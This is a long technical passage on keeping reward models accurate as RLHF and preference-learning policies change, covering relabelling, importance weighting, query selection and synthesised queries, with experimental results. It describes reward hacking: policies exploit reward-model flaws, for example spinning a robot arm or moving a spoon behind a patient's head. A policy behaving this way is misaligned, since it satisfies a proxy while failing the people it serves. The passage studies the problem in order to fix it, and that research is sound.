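In the example above, using one reward model up to $d = 12$ gives a gold score of 6.2, while using four reward models, each for a distance of 3, gives 22.8. The benefit of refreshing is $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, and each extra round of labelling adds less than the previous one. Gao and colleagues' calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and they expect it to stop holding once the stages become very short.

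The assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant is doubtful because comparisons tend to get harder as the policy improves. Touvron and colleagues report that, over successive batches, labellers were unsure about a growing share of pairs or rated them negligibly different. Their helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs they rated closest, where guessing would give 50%.

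Labels on close pairs are also less reliable. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated the strength of each preference by averaging the score gaps from ten reward models, then relabelled a validation set with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest estimated preference, and on 54.4% of pairs with an estimated strength near zero. A fresh, fully on-policy batch can therefore teach the reward model little, particularly if the policy now gives nearly the same answer every time.

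### What to do with the old comparisons

After several rounds, most of the comparisons come from earlier policies. A developer can keep the old comparisons at full weight, give them less weight, or train only on the newest batch.

Stale comparisons are already labelled, unlike out-of-distribution queries, so keeping a comparison between two shuffles leaves just as many labels for strides. But it can still reduce the influence of stride comparisons on the reward model, because the model is fitted to reduce the loss on both.

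After five equal-sized rounds, only a fifth of the comparisons come from the current policy, so $w = 0.8$ and, by the mixture inequality, the error on that policy could reach five times the average error on the labelled data. Training on the newest round alone removes that factor but leaves only a fifth of the labels, which raises the average error by a factor of about 2.2 if error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Dropping the old data therefore looks better on these worst-case bounds.

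However, the worst case requires nearly all the error to fall on current behaviour, which is unlikely if the network has enough capacity to fit both old and new comparisons. The old labels are also still correct, since a shuffle is better than a fall even after the robot has learned to walk well. A reward model trained only on comparisons between good strides has no labels showing this. If the next update makes falling score well, the policy can return to a mistake that labellers corrected months earlier.

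*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests these choices over several rounds of language-model training, again using a gold reward model in place of human judgments. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, though the gains also got smaller.

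In the same experiments, restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. If the robot's policy has learned to dive, it may produce only small variations on that dive. New labels would rank those dives against each other, and training would have few upright steps to reinforce.

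Touvron and colleagues ran into a related problem with the policy's own training data. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 2's chat model only on the best responses from the previous version, and it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Results improved when they added back top responses from all earlier versions. These responses were examples for the policy to imitate rather than comparisons for a reward model, but the results show that the latest version's output can lack something an earlier version did well.

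The evidence therefore favours keeping old comparisons by default. Dropping them makes more sense when people's preferences or the labelling instructions have changed, since the old labels may then be wrong as well as stale.

### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting keeps the old comparisons but changes how much each one counts. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each comparison's loss by the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. If a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ came from independent samples, the weight is

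$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The labeller's judgement doesn't appear in the formula because it depends on the responses, not on which policy generated them. If both responses are three times as likely under the new policy, their comparison gets nine times the weight. The method needs no new responses or labels, since a language model can compute the probability of any response, but it requires refitting the reward model after every policy update.

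In expectation, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons drawn from the new policy. The weighting matters most when a reward model can't fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose it can score gaits only by speed, and speed is good in a slow shuffle but bad in a fast one. The weights make it fit the kind of shuffle the robot now uses. In experiments on summarisation and chatbot data, the correction led to a better final policy than standard RLHF.

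The weights become a problem as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons have weight 10 and the other 990 have weight 0.1. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum_i v_i)^2/\sum_i v_i^2$ for weights $v_i$, gives about 39. The reward model is then about as uncertain as if the labellers had made only 39 comparisons. Long responses make this worse, because their probabilities are products over tokens. If an update raises the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 5%, the whole response becomes 131 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

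Weighting also can't supply comparisons for behaviour the policy has never shown before. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of behaviour, no weighting of labels on the four original kinds reduces the error on the 12 new ones, so the average error after the update stays at 0.55. Importance weighting suits a policy that has only changed how often it does familiar things.

### Using the new policy's responses without labels

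Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use new responses from the policy without having anyone judge them. They started from the observation that, on 1,000 prompts, the reward model's scores for two responses from the policy grew more similar as training went on. They took this as a sign that the reward model could no longer tell good responses from bad.

To measure how far apart the scores are, they sample $k$ responses to a prompt and compute

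$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|\hat r(y_i)-\hat r(y_j)|\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap grows. Each training step then works as follows.

1. The procedure temporarily shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases $J$ on the new responses.
2. It computes the ordinary preference loss on the old labelled comparisons, using the shifted parameters.
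3. It applies the resulting gradient to the original parameters.

For a small shift of size $\eta$, the loss in the second step is approximately $L + \eta\,\nabla L \cdot \nabla J$. Minimising this loss favours parameters for which spreading out the new scores also improves the fit to the old labels. This is meant to help the reward model learn more from old comparisons that involve distinctions still relevant to the new responses.

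Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for several rounds without adding labels. People then compared its responses with those of the original fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
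| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 |

The win rate falls in the last reported round of every column. With 100 prompts, each drop alone could be due to chance, but GPT-4's judgements show the same three declines. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept increasing while perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues say they still need human or GPT-4 evaluation to tell when to stop.

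The method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, winning 58% of the human comparisons on harmless dialogue and losing 18%. These figures come from the best of several rounds, which somewhat favors the method. No baseline trained the policy with an ordinary reward model for the same number of rounds, so it is unclear how much the meta-learning step contributed.

$J$ depends on the absolute difference between two scores, so it has the same value whether the better or the worse response scores higher. Information about which response is better must come from the old comparisons. If their labels support the wrong ranking of the new responses, spreading the scores apart makes the error larger.

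Scores may narrow even when the reward model is accurate, because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses more alike, and similar responses should get similar scores. The method can't distinguish this from a loss of accuracy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed about the same under MetaRM, but those comparisons came from the original preference data, so this result doesn't show why the scores narrowed.

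### Relabelling a selection of new responses

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, obtain new labels from GPT-4, but only for selected responses. Their method, uncertainty-gradient based data augmentation (UGDA), trains an ensemble of three reward models, uses their average score to train the policy, and saves the responses that the policy produces during training.

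The method keeps the half of these responses on which the three reward models disagree most, then narrows that to the half with the greatest influence on validation performance, as estimated from their gradients. GPT-4 scores the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. The method converts these scores to the reward models' scale, refits the reward models to them and trains the policy again.

A reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 69.3% accuracy on a helpfulness test, compared with 62.3% for the standard baseline. On harmlessness it reached 68.5%, compared with 62.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from relabelling itself, since a baseline that retrained the reward models on a random quarter of the responses, also graded by GPT-4, scored 66.4% and 66.1%. Careful selection accounts for the remaining 2.9 and 2.4 percentage points.

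These accuracies were measured on test pairs from a public dataset, not on the updated policy's responses, so they are only indirect evidence that UGDA corrects for the change in the policy. The policy results also favour UGDA. On the helpfulness test, a larger reward model scored UGDA's responses 0.83 on average, against 0.69 for random relabelling. Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare responses, but this comparison may favour a policy trained on GPT-4's own grades.

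UGDA did not beat the baselines on a reasoning benchmark. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because few of the selected responses were to reasoning tasks. Relabelling can't fix a reward model on tasks that rarely appear in the policy's training.

Its selection rule can also miss the most harmful errors. If all three reward models overrate a headlong dive by the same amount, they don't disagree, so the dive is never sent to GPT-4. This can easily happen, since the models share a base model and the same original comparisons. Labelling some randomly chosen high-scoring responses would be a simple safeguard.

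### Refreshing while the policy moves a long way

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim et al., 2026) tests repeated labelling under larger changes in behaviour. The goal is to make pretrained robots do things they would almost never do at first, such as carrying an object along a much higher path. In each round, the robot produces a batch of trajectories, and a user selects those closest to the desired behaviour.

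PrefPI works without a reward model. It trains one branch of the policy on the preferred trajectories and another on all successful ones, then exaggerates the difference between the two when choosing actions. If the preferred trajectories are slightly higher than the rest, the next policy tends to go higher still. On a real robot arm, three rounds with 50 trajectories each raised the object's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

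The experiments are relevant to reward models because two of the baselines, FDPP and DSRL, train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. Rho and colleagues refitted both reward models with new labels in every round because they expected a model trained only on the initial trajectories to become unreliable. All methods received the same number of labels.

Refitting didn't guarantee success. FDPP achieved the largest shift on a task that required the gripper to take a wider path, and it completed that task more often than PrefPI did. But it made no meaningful progress on a task that rewarded speed. DSRL barely changed the robot's behaviour on any of the three tasks, possibly because its reinforcement learning changes only the random noise from which the pretrained policy generates actions.

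FDPP also did poorly on a more ordinary problem, in which the robots already succeeded about half the time and labellers preferred successes. Rho and colleagues suggest that 50 labels per round may be too few to learn an accurate reward, even for familiar behaviour. The experiments show that fresh labels are not enough when each round is small or the learning algorithm can't change the policy, but they don't measure how much the refitting helped, because they don't include a frozen reward model for comparison.

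### What fresh labels can't reach

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy corrects overrated behaviour much better than underrated behaviour. If the reward model for a walking robot overrates dives, the policy starts diving, labellers see the dives, and the next reward model scores them lower. If it underrates long strides, the policy avoids them, so labellers never see any and the score stays too low. The reward model can then be accurate on everything the robot does, while the robot keeps shuffling because long strides are still underrated.

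How quickly a policy can get out of this position depends on how much its own behaviour varies. On the wide-path task, the gripper's initial detour averaged 1.90 centimetres over 250 attempts, with a standard deviation of only 0.022 centimetres. If those detours followed a normal distribution, the widest of 50 would on average exceed the mean by about half a millimetre, which would give a labeller very little basis for choosing between them.

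Rho and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training two starting policies to lift a bowl to an average height of about 15 centimetres. The demonstrations for one policy ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres, and those for the other from 14 to 16. After training with PrefPI, the more varied policy lifted the bowl to about 24 centimetres and still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the less varied one lifted it to about 20 centimetres and its success rate fell to roughly 50%. More random exploration during data collection might provide some of this variety, but it would also produce more bad behaviour on a real robot.

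Labels on the current policy's trajectories cover a behaviour only after the policy has tried it, which is too late to prevent harm such as a fall down a staircase. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, baselines that kept collecting such labels still failed.

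## What goes wrong when too much of the data lies outside the policy's distribution?

Too many out-of-distribution comparisons can make a reward model worse. They use up labels needed for the current policy's behaviour, and they can lower a small model's accuracy on that behaviour. People may judge strange behaviour less reliably, and comparisons between very different trajectories can teach the reward model to rely on a shortcut instead of judging quality. The evidence for wasted labels is much stronger than for the other three problems.

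### Labels spent on abandoned behaviour

A common way to choose the comparisons that would be most useful for training a reward model is to train several reward models from different random starting points and query the pairs on which their predictions disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that this impaired performance on some tasks, but in *Uni-RLHF* (2024) it beat random choice when crowdworkers labelled 100 pairs from a fixed dataset. *LEMUR* (2026) tested a related method, which picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest for the reward model to predict, and found only a modest gain over random choice.

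Hu and colleagues call their explanation query-policy misalignment. The selected pairs often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so the labels improve the reward model where the policy doesn't use it.

The simplest example is a navigation task on a plane. An agent starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A program labels eight pairs of five-step segments, one pair at a time, by comparing their true rewards.

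Hu and colleagues ran this task with PEBBLE, a widely used 2021 method that stores the agent's trajectories in a replay buffer and draws queries from them. The first query was random in every run. After that, one version kept choosing at random, another chose by disagreement, and a third chose from the most recently collected segments. The random and disagreement versions typically picked segments outside the area the current policy visited, and the agent did much worse with them than with the version that used recent segments.

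The reward function learned from recent segments discouraged detours more strictly than the true one, which made it more useful for an agent that was still wandering. Accuracy over the whole plane was therefore a poor predictor of how well the agent would learn.

Eight labels on a toy problem are weak evidence, so Hu and colleagues also studied simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. Each time PEBBLE chose queries, they calculated how likely the queried segments were under the current policy, and found that the likelihoods were low. Restricting the queries to recent trajectories raised these likelihoods substantially and, with no other change to PEBBLE, improved performance considerably on all three tasks they tried.

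### The mixing test

Hu and colleagues built a method, QPA, around this idea. On most tasks it draws queries at random from the ten most recent trajectories. To test whether some exploration would help, they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer instead. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined.

This experiment comes close to varying $w$ alone. The true out-of-distribution shares were slightly below 20% and 50%, because the full buffer also contains the ten recent trajectories. Hu and colleagues published learning curves for this test but no summary scores. They tested no shares between 0 and 20%, so a share of 5% might have been harmless or even useful.

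The buffer is also an unpromising source of useful out-of-distribution behaviour. Hu and colleagues point out that a random draw from it includes high-reward behaviour only by chance. Sampling this way resembles spreading labels over all 96 other kinds in the 100-kinds example, which gained almost nothing.

The main results compare QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions for unlabelled pairs. The last column shows the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Each entry is a mean and standard deviation over the final evaluations of five runs. Entries are episode returns, except for Drawer-open, where they are success rates in percent.

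| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk, 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Drawer-open, 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

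With only five runs, each lead has to be judged against its standard error. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, QPA leads PEBBLE by 414 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over SURF is 192 points, or about two standard errors. On Quadruped-walk, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is smaller than its standard error, and on Drawer-open the methods are hard to tell apart.

On Walker-walk, QPA's lead over PEBBLE shrinks from 467 points with 60 labels to 292 with 150. We would expect this if PEBBLE's problem is that it wastes labels, since waste matters less when labels are plentiful. But part of the narrowing may be because scores have a ceiling near 949.

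### How much of the gain comes from query choice

QPA makes two other changes to PEBBLE. It draws half of the experience for its value updates from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs that keep the same label. The 414-point lead is the combined effect of all three changes.

Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Choosing recent queries helped by itself, and the change to experience replay alone gave a slight improvement on some tasks. Combining the two was essential to QPA's full performance. Cutting up the labelled pairs helped on most but not all tasks.

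Recent queries and recent experience plausibly work well together because drawing more experience from recent trajectories reduces the influence of poor rewards on old behaviour. PEBBLE updates its value estimates from stored experience, both old and new, using rewards from the reward model. If the labels cover only recent behaviour, the rewards on old behaviour may be poor.

The experimental setup also favours recent queries in ways that may not carry over to other settings. On Walker-walk, ten new labels arrived every 20,000 steps, so while labelling continued, the policy had little time to move away from the labelled behaviour. On some four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent given the true reward, then stagnated after the labels stopped. A reward model fitted closely to current behaviour seems to need regular new labels.

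Hu and colleagues tested each agent in the environment where it trained, which was unlikely to reveal any benefit from labels on rare dangers. Their out-of-distribution data came from the agent's own earlier behavior, not from a deliberate search for novel behavior.

A program generated most of the labels. In one small test, two people provided 100 labels for the cheetah, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The people also exposed a flaw in the program, which scored only forward speed and so ranked a cheetah that was lying down but sliding forward above one that was standing still.

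### Later tests of relevant queries

Old behaviour can still be relevant if the policy has changed little or has returned to it. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore measure relevance directly. For each stored trajectory, they add up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

They then sample trajectories in proportion to

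$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{O(\tau)-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $O$ over the buffer. A trajectory two standard deviations above the mean is twice as likely to be sampled as one that is one standard deviation above it, and a below-average trajectory is never sampled. Among pairs built from these trajectories, DUO keeps those on which three reward models disagree most, then uses clustering to remove near-duplicates.

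DUO beat QPA on most of the seven control tasks, but fell slightly behind on the cheetah running task and when the simulated labeller sometimes gave wrong answers. Removing any of DUO's three parts made it worse, so uncertainty and diversity help when they select among relevant queries. This fits Hu and colleagues' diagnosis, but it also means that choosing queries by relevance alone doesn't make the best use of labels.

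DUO's clustering step often returns fewer queries per session, so its labelling continues later into training. This complicates the comparison with other methods. Feng and colleagues tested the effect on a four-legged walking task by extending the labelling period for the other methods too. Those methods all improved, though DUO still did better, so results depend on when labels are collected as well as which queries are chosen.

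In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree that queries from outdated experience are less informative. But they argue that relying only on the policy's likely behaviour gives guidance that is too local. They also argue that the reward model overfits to early labels and the agent overestimates its rewards. They therefore reset the reward model and the value estimates selectively during training, while still choosing queries that are likely under the current policy.

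Queries can also be too similar to each other. Hu and colleagues compared buffers of 5, 10 and 50 recent trajectories. The buffer of 50 gave no improvement on a four-legged running task, probably because it contained too much old behaviour. The buffer of 5 wasn't always better than the buffer of 10, and they suggest that segments from a very small buffer may be nearly identical. For the robot-arm tasks they used 30 or 60 trajectories, so the useful buffer size varies between tasks.

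Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels on near-identical pairs give little information about the reward. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight multiplied by speed. When two clips are close in quality, their label gives information about the weight in proportion to the square of their difference in speed. Halving that difference leaves a quarter of the information, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as many labels.

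*PB$^2$* (2025) tries to get variety without using old behaviour by training several deliberately different policies at once and drawing queries from the recent trajectories of each. Some of those trajectories may be out of distribution for the main policy, but they come from agents that are still learning.

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) also supports choosing by disagreement, though its rewards come from computationally intensive calculations rather than human judgements. In one task, an agent builds molecules step by step while reward models predict their chemical properties. Of the strategies tested for selecting which molecules to calculate exactly, choosing those on which three reward models disagreed most worked best.

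The candidates were molecules the agent had generated during training, so this result doesn't support labelling behaviour from outside the policy's distribution. Eberhard and colleagues add that even choosing at random among visited states can work well in some applications, as long as the labelled data follows the agent's exploration. Like DUO, their method uses disagreement to choose what to label from the agent's own experience.

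In their tasks, the need for new labels also depended on how far the agent could move from the initial data. When the agent could make only five changes to an existing molecule, a reward model trained once did as well as one that kept receiving new labels. When it could take 40 steps, it built molecules much larger than those in the initial data, and agents with a fixed reward model did worse than those whose model kept receiving new labels.

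### When the model can't fit everything

Extra out-of-distribution labels could harm a reward model even if they were free. A model with limited capacity may be unable to fit both the policy's current behaviour and behaviour far from it, so improving the fit to one would worsen the fit to the other.

Suppose a reward model scores a gait as $\theta$ times its speed and can use nothing else. The current policy shuffles, and labellers always prefer the faster shuffle. The out-of-distribution clips show reckless running, and labellers always prefer the slower run. If the clips in every pair differ by one unit of speed, the best fit to a mixture with out-of-distribution share $w$ is

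$$\theta = \log\frac{1-w}{w}$$

At $w = 0.2$, $\theta$ is 1.39, and the model still scores faster shuffles higher. $\theta$ falls to 0.41 at $w = 0.4$ and to zero at $w = 0.5$. Above $w = 0.5$, the model ranks every pair of shuffles in the wrong order, even though none of the labels are wrong.

Out-of-distribution pairs can have an influence disproportionate to their number. If the runs in each pair differ by three units of speed while the shuffles still differ by one, the ranking of shuffles reverses once $w$ exceeds 0.25.

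A larger model could learn that speed is good in a shuffle and bad in a run, which would remove the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues improved results by reweighting old comparisons, which is consistent with some conflict of this kind in language models but doesn't measure it directly. A proper test would keep the current-policy labels fixed, vary the amount of out-of-distribution data, and repeat this with reward models of several sizes.

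Eberhard and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the conflict is usually severe. They kept the initial data, about 134,000 small molecules, in every round of retraining, so the roughly 4,000 molecules labelled during training made up about 3% of the data by the end. The agent still did about as well as one trained on exact rewards. Many of the old labels stayed relevant, because the agent built each molecule from scratch and passed through small ones on the way. Even so, the result suggests that a high share of old data matters less when the labels already exist than when they displace new ones.

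### Judging strange behaviour

A labeller who has watched hundreds of shuffles knows what a good one looks like, but may have no consistent view about which of two odd falls is better. Many of the labels on such pairs could therefore be close to guesses.

Labelling errors remove a larger share of the information than the share of labels they affect. Suppose labellers comparing two clips of nearly equal quality give the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, on top of the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. Each label then carries $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much information as it would without these errors. A 10% error rate leaves 64% of the information. A 30% error rate leaves 16%, so labellers would need to make about six times as many comparisons to provide the same information.

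Experiments with simulated labellers confirm that labelling errors are harmful. *RIME* (2024) notes that reversed labels were especially harmful in earlier benchmark results. It also recommends training the agent to explore before asking for any labels, because queries from a random policy often teach the reward model little. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs that people should find easy to compare, and its experiments also show that noisy labels seriously reduce performance.

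None of this shows that people make more errors on out-of-distribution trajectories, because the programs in these experiments make errors at rates the researchers choose. To measure the effect, researchers would need people to label both kinds of pair, preferably more than once, and then compare how often the labels agree for each kind.

Some pairs that include an out-of-distribution trajectory may be easier to compare than pairs of the policy's own trajectories. A fall is easy to compare with a clean stride, for example, while a policy's own trajectories can become harder to rank as it improves, as Meta found with Llama 2. Pairs in which both trajectories are strange, such as two synthesised ones, are probably the hardest to compare.

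Letting people skip difficult pairs avoids some guesses, and Hu and colleagues allowed this in their test with human labels. They didn't count skipped pairs towards the 100 labels, so that number doesn't reflect the time people spent on them. If people skip out-of-distribution pairs more often, each usable label takes more time to collect.

Skipping pairs can also remove information that the reward model needs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a labeller who skips a pair when both trajectories are poor. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect labeller, but the trained policy was far worse. Labelling bad behaviour therefore seems worth some effort, even when both trajectories are failures.

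### Shortcuts from easy contrasts

Comparisons between very different trajectories are often easy to predict for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer compares a summariser's outputs with a stronger model's, and the stronger model wins 95% of the time. All of the stronger model's summaries begin with a headline, and none of the summariser's do. A reward model can predict these labels with 95% accuracy by giving a headline $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 points, and ignoring the rest of the summary.

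This reward model cannot predict which of two headline-free summaries is better. If a quarter of the summaries come from the stronger model and the developer pairs them at random, 37.5% of the pairs contain one summary from each source. The reward model is right on 95% of those pairs and at chance on the other 62.5%, for an overall accuracy of about 67%. During training, the policy can then raise its reward by 2.9 points by adding a headline to a bad summary.

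Crossing pairs are still necessary for learning the offset between two sources. The shortcut predicts the labels less well when the winning source varies. If the stronger model won only 60% of the crossing pairs, the headline would add about 0.4 points to the reward, and the reward model would have to use other features to predict the labels well. Adding headlines to some of the summariser's outputs before labelling would weaken the link between format and source.

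Tien and colleagues studied similar shortcuts in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. They produced a wide range of trajectories by making an expert policy act at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A program then labelled pairs of trajectories using the true reward.

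With 52,326 labelled pairs per task, the reward models were highly accurate on separate test pairs. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

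The learned reward models also scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the failures came from the learned rewards rather than from poor optimization by reinforcement learning.

In the feeding task, almost every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the signed position of the spoon relative to the mouth predicted the labels nearly as well as its distance from the mouth. The reward model relied on signed position as a shortcut, and the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head because this earned a higher reward than feeding the patient.

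In Reacher, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The weight made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds far beyond those in the labelled data, where the same weight still applied.

Tien and colleagues tried several ways to remove the shortcuts. Removing features that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved performance on the Reacher task, but didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading feature was also needed to measure distance. Larger reward models didn't reliably produce better policies, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Performance on the scratching task improved greatly when they added an input recording whether a proper scratch had occurred.

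Having many labels didn't guarantee varied data. The 52,326 labels exactly match the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, which suggests that the researchers labelled every possible pair. Many of those pairs would have compared a competent attempt with near-random movement. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly without learning what makes one competent attempt better than another.

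These experiments show that a reward model can be highly accurate on broad data while relying on a shortcut, but they don't show that raising $w$ causes it to do so. Tien and colleagues never varied the share of out-of-distribution trajectories, and their data didn't mix outputs from separate models. The headline example is therefore only a plausible extension of their findings.

Their results are also evidence against avoiding out-of-distribution data altogether. A few labelled trajectories with the spoon behind the patient's head would have distinguished signed position from distance. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in the video game CoinRun, where agents that always find the coin on the right can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. A few levels with the coin on the left could correct this, but more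 levels with the coin on the right wouldn't, however varied their scenery.

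## How can novel trajectories be found that are worth labelling?

In CoinRun, researchers already know which feature is misleading, so adding a few levels with the coin on the left would help. Usually nobody knows this in advance, so a search for novel trajectories has to find the reward model's mistakes without a description of them. It also has to avoid the far larger number of trajectories that no policy will ever produce.

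For control tasks, researchers have generated trajectories in a learned model of the environment, picked them from the agent's past experience, or steered the agent towards them as it acts. For language models, they have trained a second policy to write responses that the reward model overrates.

### Synthesising queries

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). With the walking robot, it would work as follows.

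1. The robot moves at random, and a fitting procedure trains a generative model on the recordings. One part of this model describes the states in which episodes start, and another predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. An optimiser searches the generative model for trajectories with a high value on an acquisition function.
3. A labeller marks each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
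4. The fitting procedure retrains an ensemble of reward models on all the labels, and the search starts again.
5. When the labeller is satisfied with the reward model, the robot starts the task itself, using the learned models to plan its actions.

Each class has a fixed reward, and the reward model predicts a step's reward by averaging these, weighted by the probability it assigns to each class. In one experiment, a good step has a reward of 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so standing still would be better.

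The ideal query is the one whose label would most improve the final agent. Calculating that improvement is intractable because it requires averaging over every trajectory a retrained agent might produce. ReQueST instead uses four acquisition functions that are easier to compute, and synthesises one trajectory for each in every round.

The uncertainty function measures disagreement among the $m$ reward models in the ensemble. If $p_i$ is the set of class probabilities from model $i$ and $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average, its value for one step is

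$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

and the function averages this over the trajectory. Suppose two of four models give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, with the rest of the probability on neutral. The value is then about 0.37. If all four models give it 50%, the value is zero, because the models agree that the step is a toss-up.

A second function finds trajectories with high predicted reward. Some of these are good, and others score highly because of errors in the reward model that a policy would learn to exploit. A third finds trajectories with low predicted reward, which adds unsafe behaviour that the agent would seldom reach by itself. The novelty function finds states far from those already labelled. It averages $-e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between a new state and a labelled one. Each term is −1 at a distance of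 0 and about −0.05 at a distance of 3, so going much further adds almost nothing.

Left unchecked, any of these searches could end in a trajectory that makes no physical sense. ReQueST therefore maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is the acquisition function and $p(\tau)$ is the generative model's probability for the trajectory. The constant $\lambda$ sets how realistic a query must be. Suppose a clip of the robot stumbling has $J = 1$ and $\log p = -20$, while a clip of it walking through a wall has $J = 3$ and $\log p = -100$. At $\lambda = 0$ the search picks the wall. Above $\lambda = 0.025$ it picks the stumble.

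The probability $p(\tau)$ is the chance of the starting state multiplied by the chance of each next state given the action, with no term for how likely the policy is to choose that action. A cartwheel can therefore be realistic, because physics permits it, and still be out of distribution for the policy. Raising $\lambda$ rules out impossible behaviour without limiting the search to what the policy does now.

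### A trap the policy never visits

The clearest test of ReQueST is a navigation task on a square, in which the agent has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. During training the agent starts in the corner far from the trap. During testing it starts in the opposite corner, so the trap is in its way.

One baseline used on-policy queries, taken from an agent that maximised the current reward model. Another used queries from an agent that moved at random. Neither agent reached the trap during training, so neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their deployed agents had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

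The search also found a mistake in the reward model that nobody had planted. The model started with a few labelled demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right through neutral states to the goal, and it extrapolated that going even further up and right was good. The first queries for high predicted reward therefore landed in the far corner, where the simulated labeller marked them as neutral. Later queries clustered inside the goal.

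In a second task, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST synthesised images of the missing digits and did much better than a baseline that could query only the training digits. The test favoured ReQueST, because the researchers had trained its generative model on all ten digits.

Both results depend on conditions changing between training and testing. In tests of the same reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST was no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Labels on real trajectories were more useful there, a disadvantage of out-of-distribution labels that one would expect from the mixture inequality.

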